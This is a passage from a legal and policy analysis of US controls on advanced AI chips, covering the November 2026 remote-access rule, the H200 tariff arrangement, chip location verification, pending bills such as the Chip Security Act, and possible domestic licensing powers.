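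In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a much broader scheme, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). This AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with easier terms for close allies, and it added a control on the weights of certain closed models. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the exception for small buyers at 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. According to JD Supra, the recipient had to certify its compliance, and a shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more (some 200 H100s) required advance notice to BIS.

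The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warned that a later administration could still enforce it. The firm also noted that officials were already applying many of the same customer checks in individual deals.

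Policy then loosened in some respects and tightened in others. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the rules for H200 sales to China. In March the press reported a draft of new worldwide rules, which the administration withdrew the same month. In May BIS issued guidance on Chinese-owned subsidiaries, the companies most affected by the 2023 parent-company test. It remained unsettled throughout whether a Chinese company could rent chips that it couldn't buy.

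### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Renting had meanwhile become a large business. National Law Review describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as demand in China collapsed, because data centres there could sell computing time to Chinese customers. (Some of the chips probably went on to China themselves.)

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule released on 16 November and in force from 19 November. The rule took effect before the public could comment, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. It aims to stop companies from China and the other embargoed countries from training advanced models on American chips. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026),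 BIS cites the dangers of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, shifts in the military balance and faster development of weapons of mass destruction. The rule refers to "super intelligence" chips but leaves the performance limits in 3A090 and 4A090 unchanged.

The central provision, a new § 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence when an exporter knows that a covered chip or server is going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. The requirement applies whatever country the data centre is in, and no licence exception is available unless BIS creates one.

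The limit equals about 760 H100s (12,000,000 / 15,800), but far fewer newer chips are enough to reach it. By National Law Review's count, 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips exceed the limit, as do five GB200 racks, which hold 72 B200s each.

**Linked data centres.** An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several linked buildings. Sites count together if a network joins them so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. A digital link is enough. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider serving customers from the embargoed countries on separate infrastructure.

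**Indirect customers.** According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also applies the control to a customer from outside China that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A start-up in Singapore with no Chinese shareholders could therefore bring its cloud provider under the rule. It is less clear whether selling a Chinese company a chatbot subscription would count as providing a model.

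A chip seller must obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone from a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Sellers therefore gain no advantage by not asking. A small cloud company with poor records may also be unable to buy chips, even if it has no Chinese customers.

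**The recommender exemption.** No licence is needed for computing that a data centre provides exclusively for commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media companies use to rank products and posts. A report must first be filed with BIS. A company that trains a chatbot at night on the same chips would presumably lose the exemption, because the system must be designed and used exclusively for recommendations. The exemption depends on the operator knowing what its customers run, which is the hard part (see the earlier discussion of counting chips).

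Data centres that were already above the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Legal 500 lists as an open question what happens to a data centre that has applied but has no answer when the period ends. Shipments already under way have a separate 30 days to arrive.

### A data centre that rents out 500 chips, then 900

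Suppose an operator in Japan owns 5,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to the local subsidiary of a Chinese company. The 500 chips total 7.9 million TPP, so § 744.24 requires no licence. The operator still has to know who owns its customer, because its chip supplier will ask.

A few months later the customer wants 900 chips, which would bring the total to 14.2 million TPP. The operator would need BIS's permission before providing the extra 400, because the change of use counts as an in-country transfer even though the chips have been in Japan for years and won't move. The requirement applies even if the operator is Japanese and bought the chips second-hand from someone who didn't know how they would eventually be used.

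| What the operator does | Aggregate TPP | Licence under § 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| Rents 500 H100s to the Chinese-owned firm | 7.9 million | No |
| Rents it 900 | 14.2 million | Yes |
| Rents it 900, solely for product recommendations | 14.2 million | No, if BIS has received the report |
| Rents it 500 in Japan and 400 at a linked site in South Korea | 14.2 million | Yes |
| Rents it 900 in Texas | 14.2 million | No, because the data centre is in the United States |

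Export law applies to items that leave the country, which explains the Texas case. National Law Review points out that chips in an American data centre have never been exported, so the rule as written doesn't cover computing that Chinese companies rent there.

Renting out 900 chips also affects the Japanese operator's later orders, because whether a new shipment needs a licence depends on what the receiving data centre provides to covered companies, not on who will use the new chips. If the operator next orders 2,000 accelerators for Japanese hospitals and puts them in the same data centre, the seller needs a licence for those too. One large Chinese customer can thus put the operator's whole future supply at BIS's discretion. Many operators will probably refuse such customers, or keep them well under the limit, even if BIS never rejects an application.

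Chips totalling less than 12 million TPP can also need a licence. BIS reads an older section of the EAR, § 744.23(a)(3), as requiring one if a company from a D:5 country or Macau is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre. BIS defines this as using more than half of the data centre's total computing. If the operator owned only 800 H100s, the first 500 would be 62.5 per cent of its capacity, and on BIS's reading the chips would have needed a licence when they were shipped for that purpose.

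The limit applies to computing capacity, regardless of how long a customer rents it. Renting 900 H100s for a week exceeds the limit, but renting 750 for a year doesn't, even though it provides more than 40 times as much computing. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s could perform about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year, close to the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. A Chinese developer can therefore still train a substantial model abroad without a licence, but can't assemble in one place the tens of thousands of chips needed for a frontier training run.

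The developer could try splitting a run among providers by renting 750 chips from each of ten unrelated operators. If it then joined the ten clusters, BIS could argue that the developer had linked the data centres, but the definition seems to have been written for a single operator's network. BIS may have to settle the point in the final rule.

### The five countries, and the UAE

To address physical smuggling, a separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. When BIS reviews applications, it will consider how effective the country's own export controls are and how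 well the country cooperates on enforcement. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system.

Law firms disagree about how many countries are new. Legal 500 counts five and puts the total at about 45. Holland & Knight also lists the UAE as new. The disagreement is mostly about labels and probably arises because BIS changed the UAE's position in its country groups in July 2026. Most shipments to the UAE need a licence, as they did after 2023, but BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval, and none is needed if the recipient and all end users are on a list of approved companies.

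The exemption for American companies in the five countries, mentioned earlier, also covers foreign companies whose ultimate parent is in the United States. In exchange, the exporter must report to BIS every month, by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, the report identifies:

- the parties and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any further end users;
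- the product, its classification and its TPP;
- the quantity and the date.

An American frontier developer can therefore build in Malaysia by filing monthly paperwork, while a Malaysian or French competitor building there has to wait for permission. The exemption makes sense if American companies are less likely to divert chips, but it also gives them a commercial advantage regardless of how carefully each one guards its data centre. The exemption doesn't override § 744.24, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a licence to rent 900 H100s to a Chinese customer.

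The rule also closes a gap that let Chinese companies design their own accelerators and have foreign factories make them. BIS already presumed that an advanced logic chip belonged in 3A090.a unless the manufacturer could show otherwise, and the new rule removes some ways of showing it. Manufacturers now need a licence to ship such a chip to any destination if its designer is neither "approved" nor "authorised". Holland & Knight warn of immediate disruption for designers in Israel, which is outside the groups of countries whose companies can qualify as authorised.

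Finally, the rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights. The new limit of 12 million TPP is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a small customer each year, but it counts computing supplied to companies from the embargoed countries rather than chips shipped to a customer. A data centre in Germany with no such customers could now buy a million H100s without a licence if its records satisfied the seller.

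### How lawyers and the press have received the rule

The rule's political background has attracted as much attention as its text. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that the rule came days after Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, one of the company's customers. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, a strange statement for an agency to make about its own rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to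 issue the rule.

The practical complaints are about uncertainty, cost and enforcement. Legal 500 notes that BIS promises to review data-centre applications case by case but doesn't say which factors it will consider. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions the choice of countries, the cost of compliance and BIS's capacity to enforce the rule. Enforcement is the most serious problem, because BIS would have to find out how many chips a foreign operator is renting out and to whom, and most of its information will come from companies with an interest in the answer.

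The main legal objection is that BIS has exceeded its authority under ECRA. The statute covers the movement and use of items, and a customer who rents computing time receives no chip, software or technology. WilmerHale quotes earlier advice in which BIS said, for this reason, that providing computational capacity was not subject to the EAR. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026. The bill had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

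The objection is weak against the duty on chip sellers. A seller who ships an H100 to Japan is exporting an item, and BIS has long required licences for exports based on what the recipient will do with them. The duty on operators who already own their chips is more debatable. BIS can rely on ECRA's definition of an in-country transfer, since a data centre that starts serving a Chinese company has arguably changed the end use of its chips. A critic would answer that the operator is still using the chips to rent out computing and has only found another customer. BIS's support for the bill doesn't settle the matter, because agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have. But since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), judges decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency, so BIS can't count on winning a close case.

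BIS's position is weakest when applied to earlier projects. It maintains that the phrase "for an entity" in § 744.23(a)(3) has covered the primary remote users of data centres since 2023, and it advises companies that read the phrase more narrowly to report their own violations. National Law Review mocks the claim that the prohibition was there all along, and Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about earlier projects contestable. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), courts don't defer to an agency's new reading of its own regulation if the reading would unfairly surprise the people it binds. A cloud company that relied on BIS's published advice would therefore have a good defence. A company that bought its chips with a Chinese customer's money and built the data centre for that customer alone would have a weaker one, because those chips were "for" the customer in the ordinary sense of the word.

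Challengers may have difficulty getting any of these arguments before a judge. ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act rules out the usual lawsuit, so a challenger would have to argue that BIS had exceeded its statute or violated the Constitution, or wait for a penalty and contest it. The companies with the most money at stake also need BIS's approval for other shipments, which gives them a reason to submit comments instead of suing. Congress could resolve the question for future cases by enacting the Remote Access Security Act, but the bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

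## Payments and conditions attached to export licences

BIS can grant an export licence with conditions instead of refusing it, for example by limiting who may use the product. In January 2026 the Trump administration went further and linked licences for Nvidia's H200 to a payment of a quarter of the chips' value. A condition is easiest to defend if it reduces the risk that made the licence necessary. Inspecting the buyer's data centre does that, but a payment to the US Treasury doesn't make the chips less useful to the Chinese military.

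### The H200 arrangement

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China if the US government received 25 per cent, but he didn't say what the 25 per cent would be a share of. AMD, Intel and others would get the same terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a nonpartisan analysis for Congress, describes the two legal instruments that followed. On 14 January 2026 the President issued Proclamation 11,002, which put a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. A new BIS rule, which took effect the next day, replaced the presumption of denial for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips with case-by-case review.

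The BIS rule doesn't mention a payment. The tariff applies because of the route the chips have to take:

1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia brings it to the United States, because the rule requires an independent laboratory there to confirm that its performance is within the permitted limits.
3. Customs officials collect 25 per cent of the chip's value when it enters the country.
4. Nvidia sends the chip on to China under its licence.

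On a chip valued at $30,000, the tariff would be $7,500. The proclamation exempts imports for American data centres, research, start-ups, public bodies and most other domestic uses, and the Commerce Secretary can add more exemptions. Exporters can't easily avoid the tariff by shipping chips straight from Taiwan to China. Yang and Shah (2026) point out in *BIS’s New 2026 License Review Process for AI Chips* that BIS kept the presumption of denial for the same chips sent to China from countries other than the United States.

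The exporter must also list remote users in certain countries and certify that its customer screens users strictly, that no blacklisted company will get access, and that American buyers have enough of the product. BIS needed no new statute for the conditions on customers and testing, because they help officials judge the risk of a sale that BIS could have refused.

### Whether the tariff is lawful

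Section 232 lets the President "adjust the imports" of a product if the Commerce Secretary finds that they threaten national security. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that this includes charging fees on imports, and in February 2026 it contrasted Section 232 with the emergency-powers statute, which it held doesn't authorise tariffs. The President can therefore use a tariff to adjust imports, but the Congressional Research Service calls it debatable whether this tariff does so.

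The objection to the tariff is that it seems designed to collect money for permission to export. The Secretary found that America makes too few chips and depends on foreign suppliers, and taxing chips that stop briefly in America on their way to China does little to solve either problem. Most of these chips enter the country only because BIS requires them to be tested there. The administration had also announced a similar deal with chipmakers four months before the Secretary reported. On this view, the government is "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", as the Service puts it.

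Defenders can reply that the exemptions may not cover every domestic use, so some chips that stay in America might be taxed too. They can also argue that a manufacturer could avoid the tariff by making its chips in the United States, as the Secretary called for in the findings. The second argument is stronger, but it would be more convincing if a manufacturer planned to make H200s there for the Chinese market. The Service found it unclear whether any of the exported chips would be American-made. Courts have traditionally given presidents some latitude under tariff statutes, though *Loper Bright* may have reduced it.

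ECRA raises a separate problem because it forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration of any application" for an export licence. BIS therefore can't charge for a licence, and critics argue that the words "in connection with" also stop the government from using another statute to do so. The proclamation and the BIS rule came out within days of each other and cover the same chips. The administration's defenders again point out that the tariff and the licences don't fully overlap, since the tariff might apply to a chip that stays in the country and wouldn't apply to an American-made chip sold to China.

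Defenders also argue, more narrowly, that the ban covers fees for submitting, processing and considering an application, while an importer owes the tariff on goods whatever happens to its application. A critic could answer that Congress is unlikely to have banned a $100 filing fee while allowing a charge of 25 per cent on the sale. The Service found no court decision interpreting the ban, so predicting how a court would rule is mostly guesswork.

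The third objection is constitutional. The Export Clause forbids any tax or duty on "Articles exported from any State". The Supreme Court has applied it strictly, striking down taxes on the shipping documents for exported goods and on the marine insurance that covers them. But a general tax is lawful even if an exporter pays it. For example, the Court upheld a tax on the whole net income of a company that was mainly an exporter because the tax didn't single out exports.

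Customs officials collect the H200 tariff when the chip arrives, which helps the government argue that it is not a tax on exports. But the tariff may in practice apply only to chips that are about to be exported, and the Supreme Court has distinguished general taxes from those levied on goods "because of their intended exportation". The requirement to test the chips in America also weakens the government's case. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to China would arguably never be an article exported from a state, so by bringing the chip to America to tax it, the government may have brought it under the Export Clause.

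The government could argue that the payment is a user fee, which the clause allows if the charge fairly matches the cost of a service. But testing a $30,000 chip probably costs no more than testing a $10,000 one, whereas the tariff is three times as high. The administration doesn't appear to have made this argument.

The Export Clause is the most serious of the three objections, because Congress could amend Section 232 or the fee ban but can't authorise a tax on exports. All three would be much weaker if customs records showed that importers were regularly paying the tariff on chips for American use.

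It is unclear who would bring the case. If Nvidia and AMD sued, they might win back the 25 per cent but lose the licences, since the government could respond by refusing the sales. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in a Delaware state court in January 2026, citing the fee ban, but they sought access to company records, not an end to the arrangement. The sums at stake may also be smaller than the announcement suggested, because no approved chips had shipped by May and, as Lau and colleagues report, Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

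### Checking where a chip is

A technical condition is easier to connect with the purpose of export controls. Smugglers typically buy chips legally through a shell company in a third country, relabel them and send them on to China, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. It cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reaching China in three months. A licence that names a data centre in Malaysia does little to prevent this smuggling if nobody can tell whether the chips are still there.

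Location verification by timed signals would let an exporter or an official check without visiting. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a cryptographic key that identifies it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of *t* seconds puts an upper limit on the distance to the chip:

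$$d \leq \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the server is in Singapore and receives a reply in 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 900 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia but not in China. Even Hainan, China's southern island province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The real distance is usually well below the limit, since signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely in a straight line. With several servers, each reply limits the chip to a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

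Only a quick reply is good evidence of where a chip is. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from a chip 6,000 kilometres away or from a nearby chip on a busy network. Near a border, the circle of possible locations may include both countries unless a server is close by.

The method also depends on keeping the key secret, because anyone who extracted it could have another machine answer for a chip that had been moved. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate the method as highly effective and relatively cheap, but note that it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. It also can't show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company renting an H100 in Malaysia wouldn't trigger an alarm.

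Avellar and Grunewald suggest timed signals as a first check, followed by video or physical inspection if something looks wrong. Inspectors make mistakes too. American prosecutors allege that men linked to the server maker Super Micro set up non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers in place of machines already smuggled to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

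BIS could require location checks now, and Avellar and Grunewald treat them as a possible condition of export. If a chip already needs a licence, BIS could write the condition into the licence. If an exporter may ship the chip without a licence, for example to Germany, BIS would first have to extend the licence requirement or change the terms for licence-free exports. A new statute would mainly oblige BIS to require the checks everywhere and by a deadline.

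### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced such a statute in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version a week later. The original bill would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Later versions would take effect more slowly and allow more flexibility. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the original with the text that a House committee approved in March 2026. In June, Huizenga offered a later version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains the full text of that amendment.

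| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | A security mechanism within one year | A security mechanism within one year, consistent with an initial study |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory | Compulsory | At the Commerce Secretary's discretion |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
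| If the Secretary finds them appropriate | Must require them | May require them | May require them |

Under the June text, a "chip security mechanism" could include non-electronic measures, such as periodic audits at the data centre or regular statements from a trusted American operator that all its chips are accounted for. The requirement covers data-centre products in the controlled classes sent to any foreign country, but not chips inside the United States. The Secretary could also keep a register of exported chips with the location and current user of each.

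If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the initial study would be due in late July 2027, draft regulations in late September, and the final rule by the end of that year. The study of stronger mechanisms could take until the end of 2028, and any requirement based on it could take until the end of 2030. That study would have to cover ways of preventing unauthorised use as well as smuggling, including how they affect performance, any security holes they create, and the cost of defeating them at scale.

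The June text of the bill states that it does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing (a block on using the chip outside a set area), or a location check that needs changes to the hardware. But it doesn't prohibit these measures, and it leaves BIS's other powers under ECRA unchanged. Whether BIS could require chips to stop working without a licence would therefore still depend on what ECRA already allows.

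Sources differ on how the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on the Chip Security Act. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote on 26 March, while the action record reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* gives 42 votes to none. A separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, has passed the Senate, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information but wouldn't require anyone to track chips.

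The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. In July, Senate leaders planned to include it in a package of amendments to the defence bill, according to a press item on the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) page. In November, the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) treated it as already part of the Senate's version. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, reports that the last obstacle to including it in the final bill was removed on 3 December, when Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave his approval. The final text had not yet appeared, and Congress still had to pass it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so passage is likely.

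The bill could also benefit the chip industry, though its supporters mostly talk about smuggling. The original version, the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), argued that tracking could allow larger and faster shipments to more countries. The June text accordingly directs the Secretary to recommend looser controls for chips that carry a mechanism. A government that can see where its chips are has less reason to refuse a sale to Malaysia, for example, but the bill does not require BIS to relax any controls.

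An industry group that includes Nvidia objected that tracking was untested and might be technically impossible. That objection now looks weaker. According to Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* report, Nvidia privately told one of the bill's sponsors that tracking was possible, and the company's new location checks for foreign cloud providers use its own tracking software. A better objection is that foreign customers may distrust a chip that sends data to the US government and buy a rival's instead. The June text allows a waiver for harm to American competitiveness, but only if the Secretary also finds that the mechanisms conflict with national security and that ECRA's other powers are not enough to deal with competing foreign chips.

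Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal expertise, thinks the bill is too weak. Her best point is that audits only have to be "periodic", so an operator who knows the date can move things before the inspectors arrive. BIS could fix this in its regulations by requiring audits at short notice, and it could also act well before the deadlines.

### American buyers first

A government can also give domestic buyers priority over foreign ones. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren proposed this in the GAIN AI Act, which they submitted in September 2025 as an amendment to that year's defence bill (Congressional Record, 2025). According to Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, chipmakers would have had to fill outstanding American orders before exporting and could not have offered foreign customers better prices. The Senate passed the defence bill, including the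 amendment, by 77 votes to 20. Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign against the amendment, with White House support, and negotiators removed it.

Part of the idea survived in BIS's rule of January 2026. An exporter seeking case-by-case review for China has to certify that American supply is sufficient and that making the chips won't take factory capacity away from similar or better products for American users. Its shipments of the product to China and Macau also can't exceed 50 per cent of the number it has shipped to American customers for domestic use. This condition, as Yang and Shah set it out, is stricter than their description of it as keeping at least half of the supply for the American market. An exporter that has shipped 100,000 chips to American customers can ship 50,000 to China, which is a third of the combined total. A company would have to ship 1.76 million chips of one model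 to American customers before it could ship 880,000 to China, which is roughly the number of chips, across all models, that Commerce had approved by May.

So BIS can set a domestic-supply condition without a new statute, at least for China. Its authority would be less certain if it tried to make a hospital in France wait for chips until a start-up in Texas had been supplied. ECRA ties controls to national security and foreign policy, and an ordinary chip shortage doesn't fall under either. BIS could argue that American leadership in AI is a matter of national security, as it did when it issued the January rule, but that argument would justify almost any restriction that helped an American company. Congress could give domestic buyers priority directly, under its power over foreign commerce. Unlike a tariff, a priority rule could let a large cloud provider with standing orders keep foreign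 customers waiting indefinitely, unless the law limited which orders counted.

### Notice to Congress

The AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) would give Congress a part in individual licence decisions. As introduced, it would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before granting certain licences for chip exports to China. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026.

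Accounts differ on what Congress could then do. Kasanmascheff writes that Congress could block a licence by passing a joint resolution within the 30 days. The Congressional Research Service describes a general ban on such licences unless Congress approves one by joint resolution. The President can veto a joint resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a president who favours a sale would usually win if Congress had to block it. That version would make licences slower and more public. If Congress instead had to approve each sale, it could stop one by doing nothing, and the rule would come close to a ban.

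Even the weaker version would have changed what legislators knew in 2026. Records that the committee's chairman released on 19 November showed that officials had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. The records ran only to 11 May, so the public learned of these decisions more than six months after officials made them. Notice would cause delay, though, and publicity might also lead officials to refuse low-risk sales that look bad.

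BIS could already notify Congress of pending licences voluntarily, but it couldn't give Congress a vote on them. A later administration could also stop the notifications, so a lasting duty to notify needs a statute.

The version of the bill that negotiators were discussing in late 2026 would also ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. According to the press item on Banks's site, senators had cut the ban from two years to 18 months. Eastland reports "at least 18 months", while Lau and colleagues call the ban in the updated bill permanent. It would apply to chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200. If the final text keeps that threshold, Nvidia could still apply to sell the H200 in China, and it would still owe the 25 per cent tariff when it imported the chips for testing.

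## Licences for chips used inside the United States

ECRA lets BIS block a chip sale to a buyer in Shanghai, but no statute gives an agency similar power over a sale to a buyer in Texas. To require a domestic licence without new legislation, an administration would have to combine powers from laws on wartime production, foreign threats, radio stations and government contracts. LawAI surveyed these and other powers in 2024, deliberately including some far-fetched ones, and concluded that they could not support full oversight of frontier AI. Several could still support part of a chip licence, and the events of June 2026 suggest that officials will stretch an existing power when they see an urgent threat.

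### Rationing under the Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, comes closest to a power to license purchases. It lets the President make companies fill some orders ahead of others, and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" among users to promote the national defence. Allocation goes further than priority because it can decide who gets anything at all. During the Korean War, officials used it to ration steel, copper and aluminium among manufacturers.

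BIS administers the main regulations under Title I, so it could declare data-centre accelerators subject to allocation. Nvidia and AMD could then deliver them only to companies with an allotment, which BIS would issue to those that met its safety conditions. LawAI describes such a scheme and a variant in which officials order developers that fail the conditions to prioritise other work. The variant could affect chips that a developer already owns.

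The Act's definition of materials includes components and finished products, so it covers chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), before rationing a material the President must find that it is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption and hardship in the civilian market. The President could probably find that AI chips are scarce and critical. But the purpose of a safety licence would be to withhold chips from buyers whom officials consider dangerous, and if the Pentagon already had all the accelerators it wanted, the President couldn't truthfully make the finding about defence needs.

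The Act defines national defence broadly, and government guidance cited by LawAI treats terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics as proper reasons for using Title I. This supports the view that AI risks are a matter of national defence, but it doesn't make the danger posed by a buyer count as a shortage.

LawAI reports that officials had not used allocation since the Cold War. Arguably the one exception came in April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to bar exports of masks, respirators and gloves without the agency's approval. This was in effect a licence requirement, and the agency imposed it within days. But hospitals were running out of masks, which is the kind of problem Title I was meant to solve.

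The Act also expires unless Congress renews it, which has happened at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. It most recently lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of part of a stopgap funding bill, would extend it to 11 December. The President signed the funding law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. If the final text kept the clause, as seems likely, the Act was still in force in early December 2026 but due to expire within days. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described both the annual defence bill and Pentagon funding as unresolved in mid-November, so another lapse was possible. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new contracts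 with a priority rating, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, and they presumably couldn't issue new chip allotments either.

Congress may also narrow Title I. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41–0 to approve H.R. 7688, which would extend the Act to 2031 but limit Title I's priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A related amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) would let the President control the civilian distribution of a material for up to a year, with one extension of up to 180 days, so a chip licence under those terms could only be temporary.

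### A register under section 705

The DPA is a much safer basis for a register of chips. Section 705 lets the President collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and inspect records and premises. BIS has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defence. According to LawAI, BIS last surveyed the American AI sector in this way in 1994.

Executive Order 14110 used section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) in a new way, by requiring continuing reports on the training of powerful models, who held their weights and how securely, and the results of safety tests. Critics objected that the DPA is about production, not restriction. LawAI finds this argument weak but concedes that earlier surveys covered an industry at a single point in time and did not set up permanent reporting. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that using section 705 in peacetime would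 intrude too far into the lives of business owners.

A future president could presumably use section 705 of the Defense Production Act to require every company with more than 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent, to report where the chips are and who uses them. Officials would then have the list of large clusters they would need to enforce an emergency licence. But section 705 gives them no power to refuse anyone a chip, and the penalty for wilfully ignoring a request is at most a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, less than the price of one H100. The reporting duty would also depend on Congress renewing the Act on time. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists a few provisions that survive a lapse, but not section 705.

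### Emergency powers, imports and radio

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lists nearly all the powers that a chip licence would need. In a declared emergency, the President may regulate or prohibit the "acquisition", "holding", "use" or "importation" of property, and may do so through licences. But a foreign country or national must have an interest in the property, and the emergency must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. A Texas developer that buys chips from a Californian company and runs them in the United States meets neither condition, unless the government can identify a foreign interest. A foreign lender with a claim on the chips might have such an interest. A foreign shareholder in the developer probably wouldn't, because shareholders don't ordinarily own a company's property.

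President Biden used IEEPA for AI in the same executive order, relying on an emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to report transactions that could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of malicious hacking. The rule was mainly meant to track foreign developers who rented the chips they couldn't import, and it would not have required reports on American customers who rented the same chips.

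Another possibility is to require a licence to import chips, since TSMC makes nearly all of the leading ones in Taiwan. IEEPA could support such a licence if the President declared a suitable emergency. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act might support one without an emergency, and it has a good precedent. From 1959 until the 1970s, companies needed a government licence to import oil under the national-security provisions of trade law, and in 1976 the Supreme Court upheld fees for those licences. But the official finding behind the chip tariff is that America depends too heavily on foreign suppliers, and refusing imports to an unsafe American developer wouldn't reduce that dependence. An import licence also wouldn't cover chips made in American factories or already in the country.

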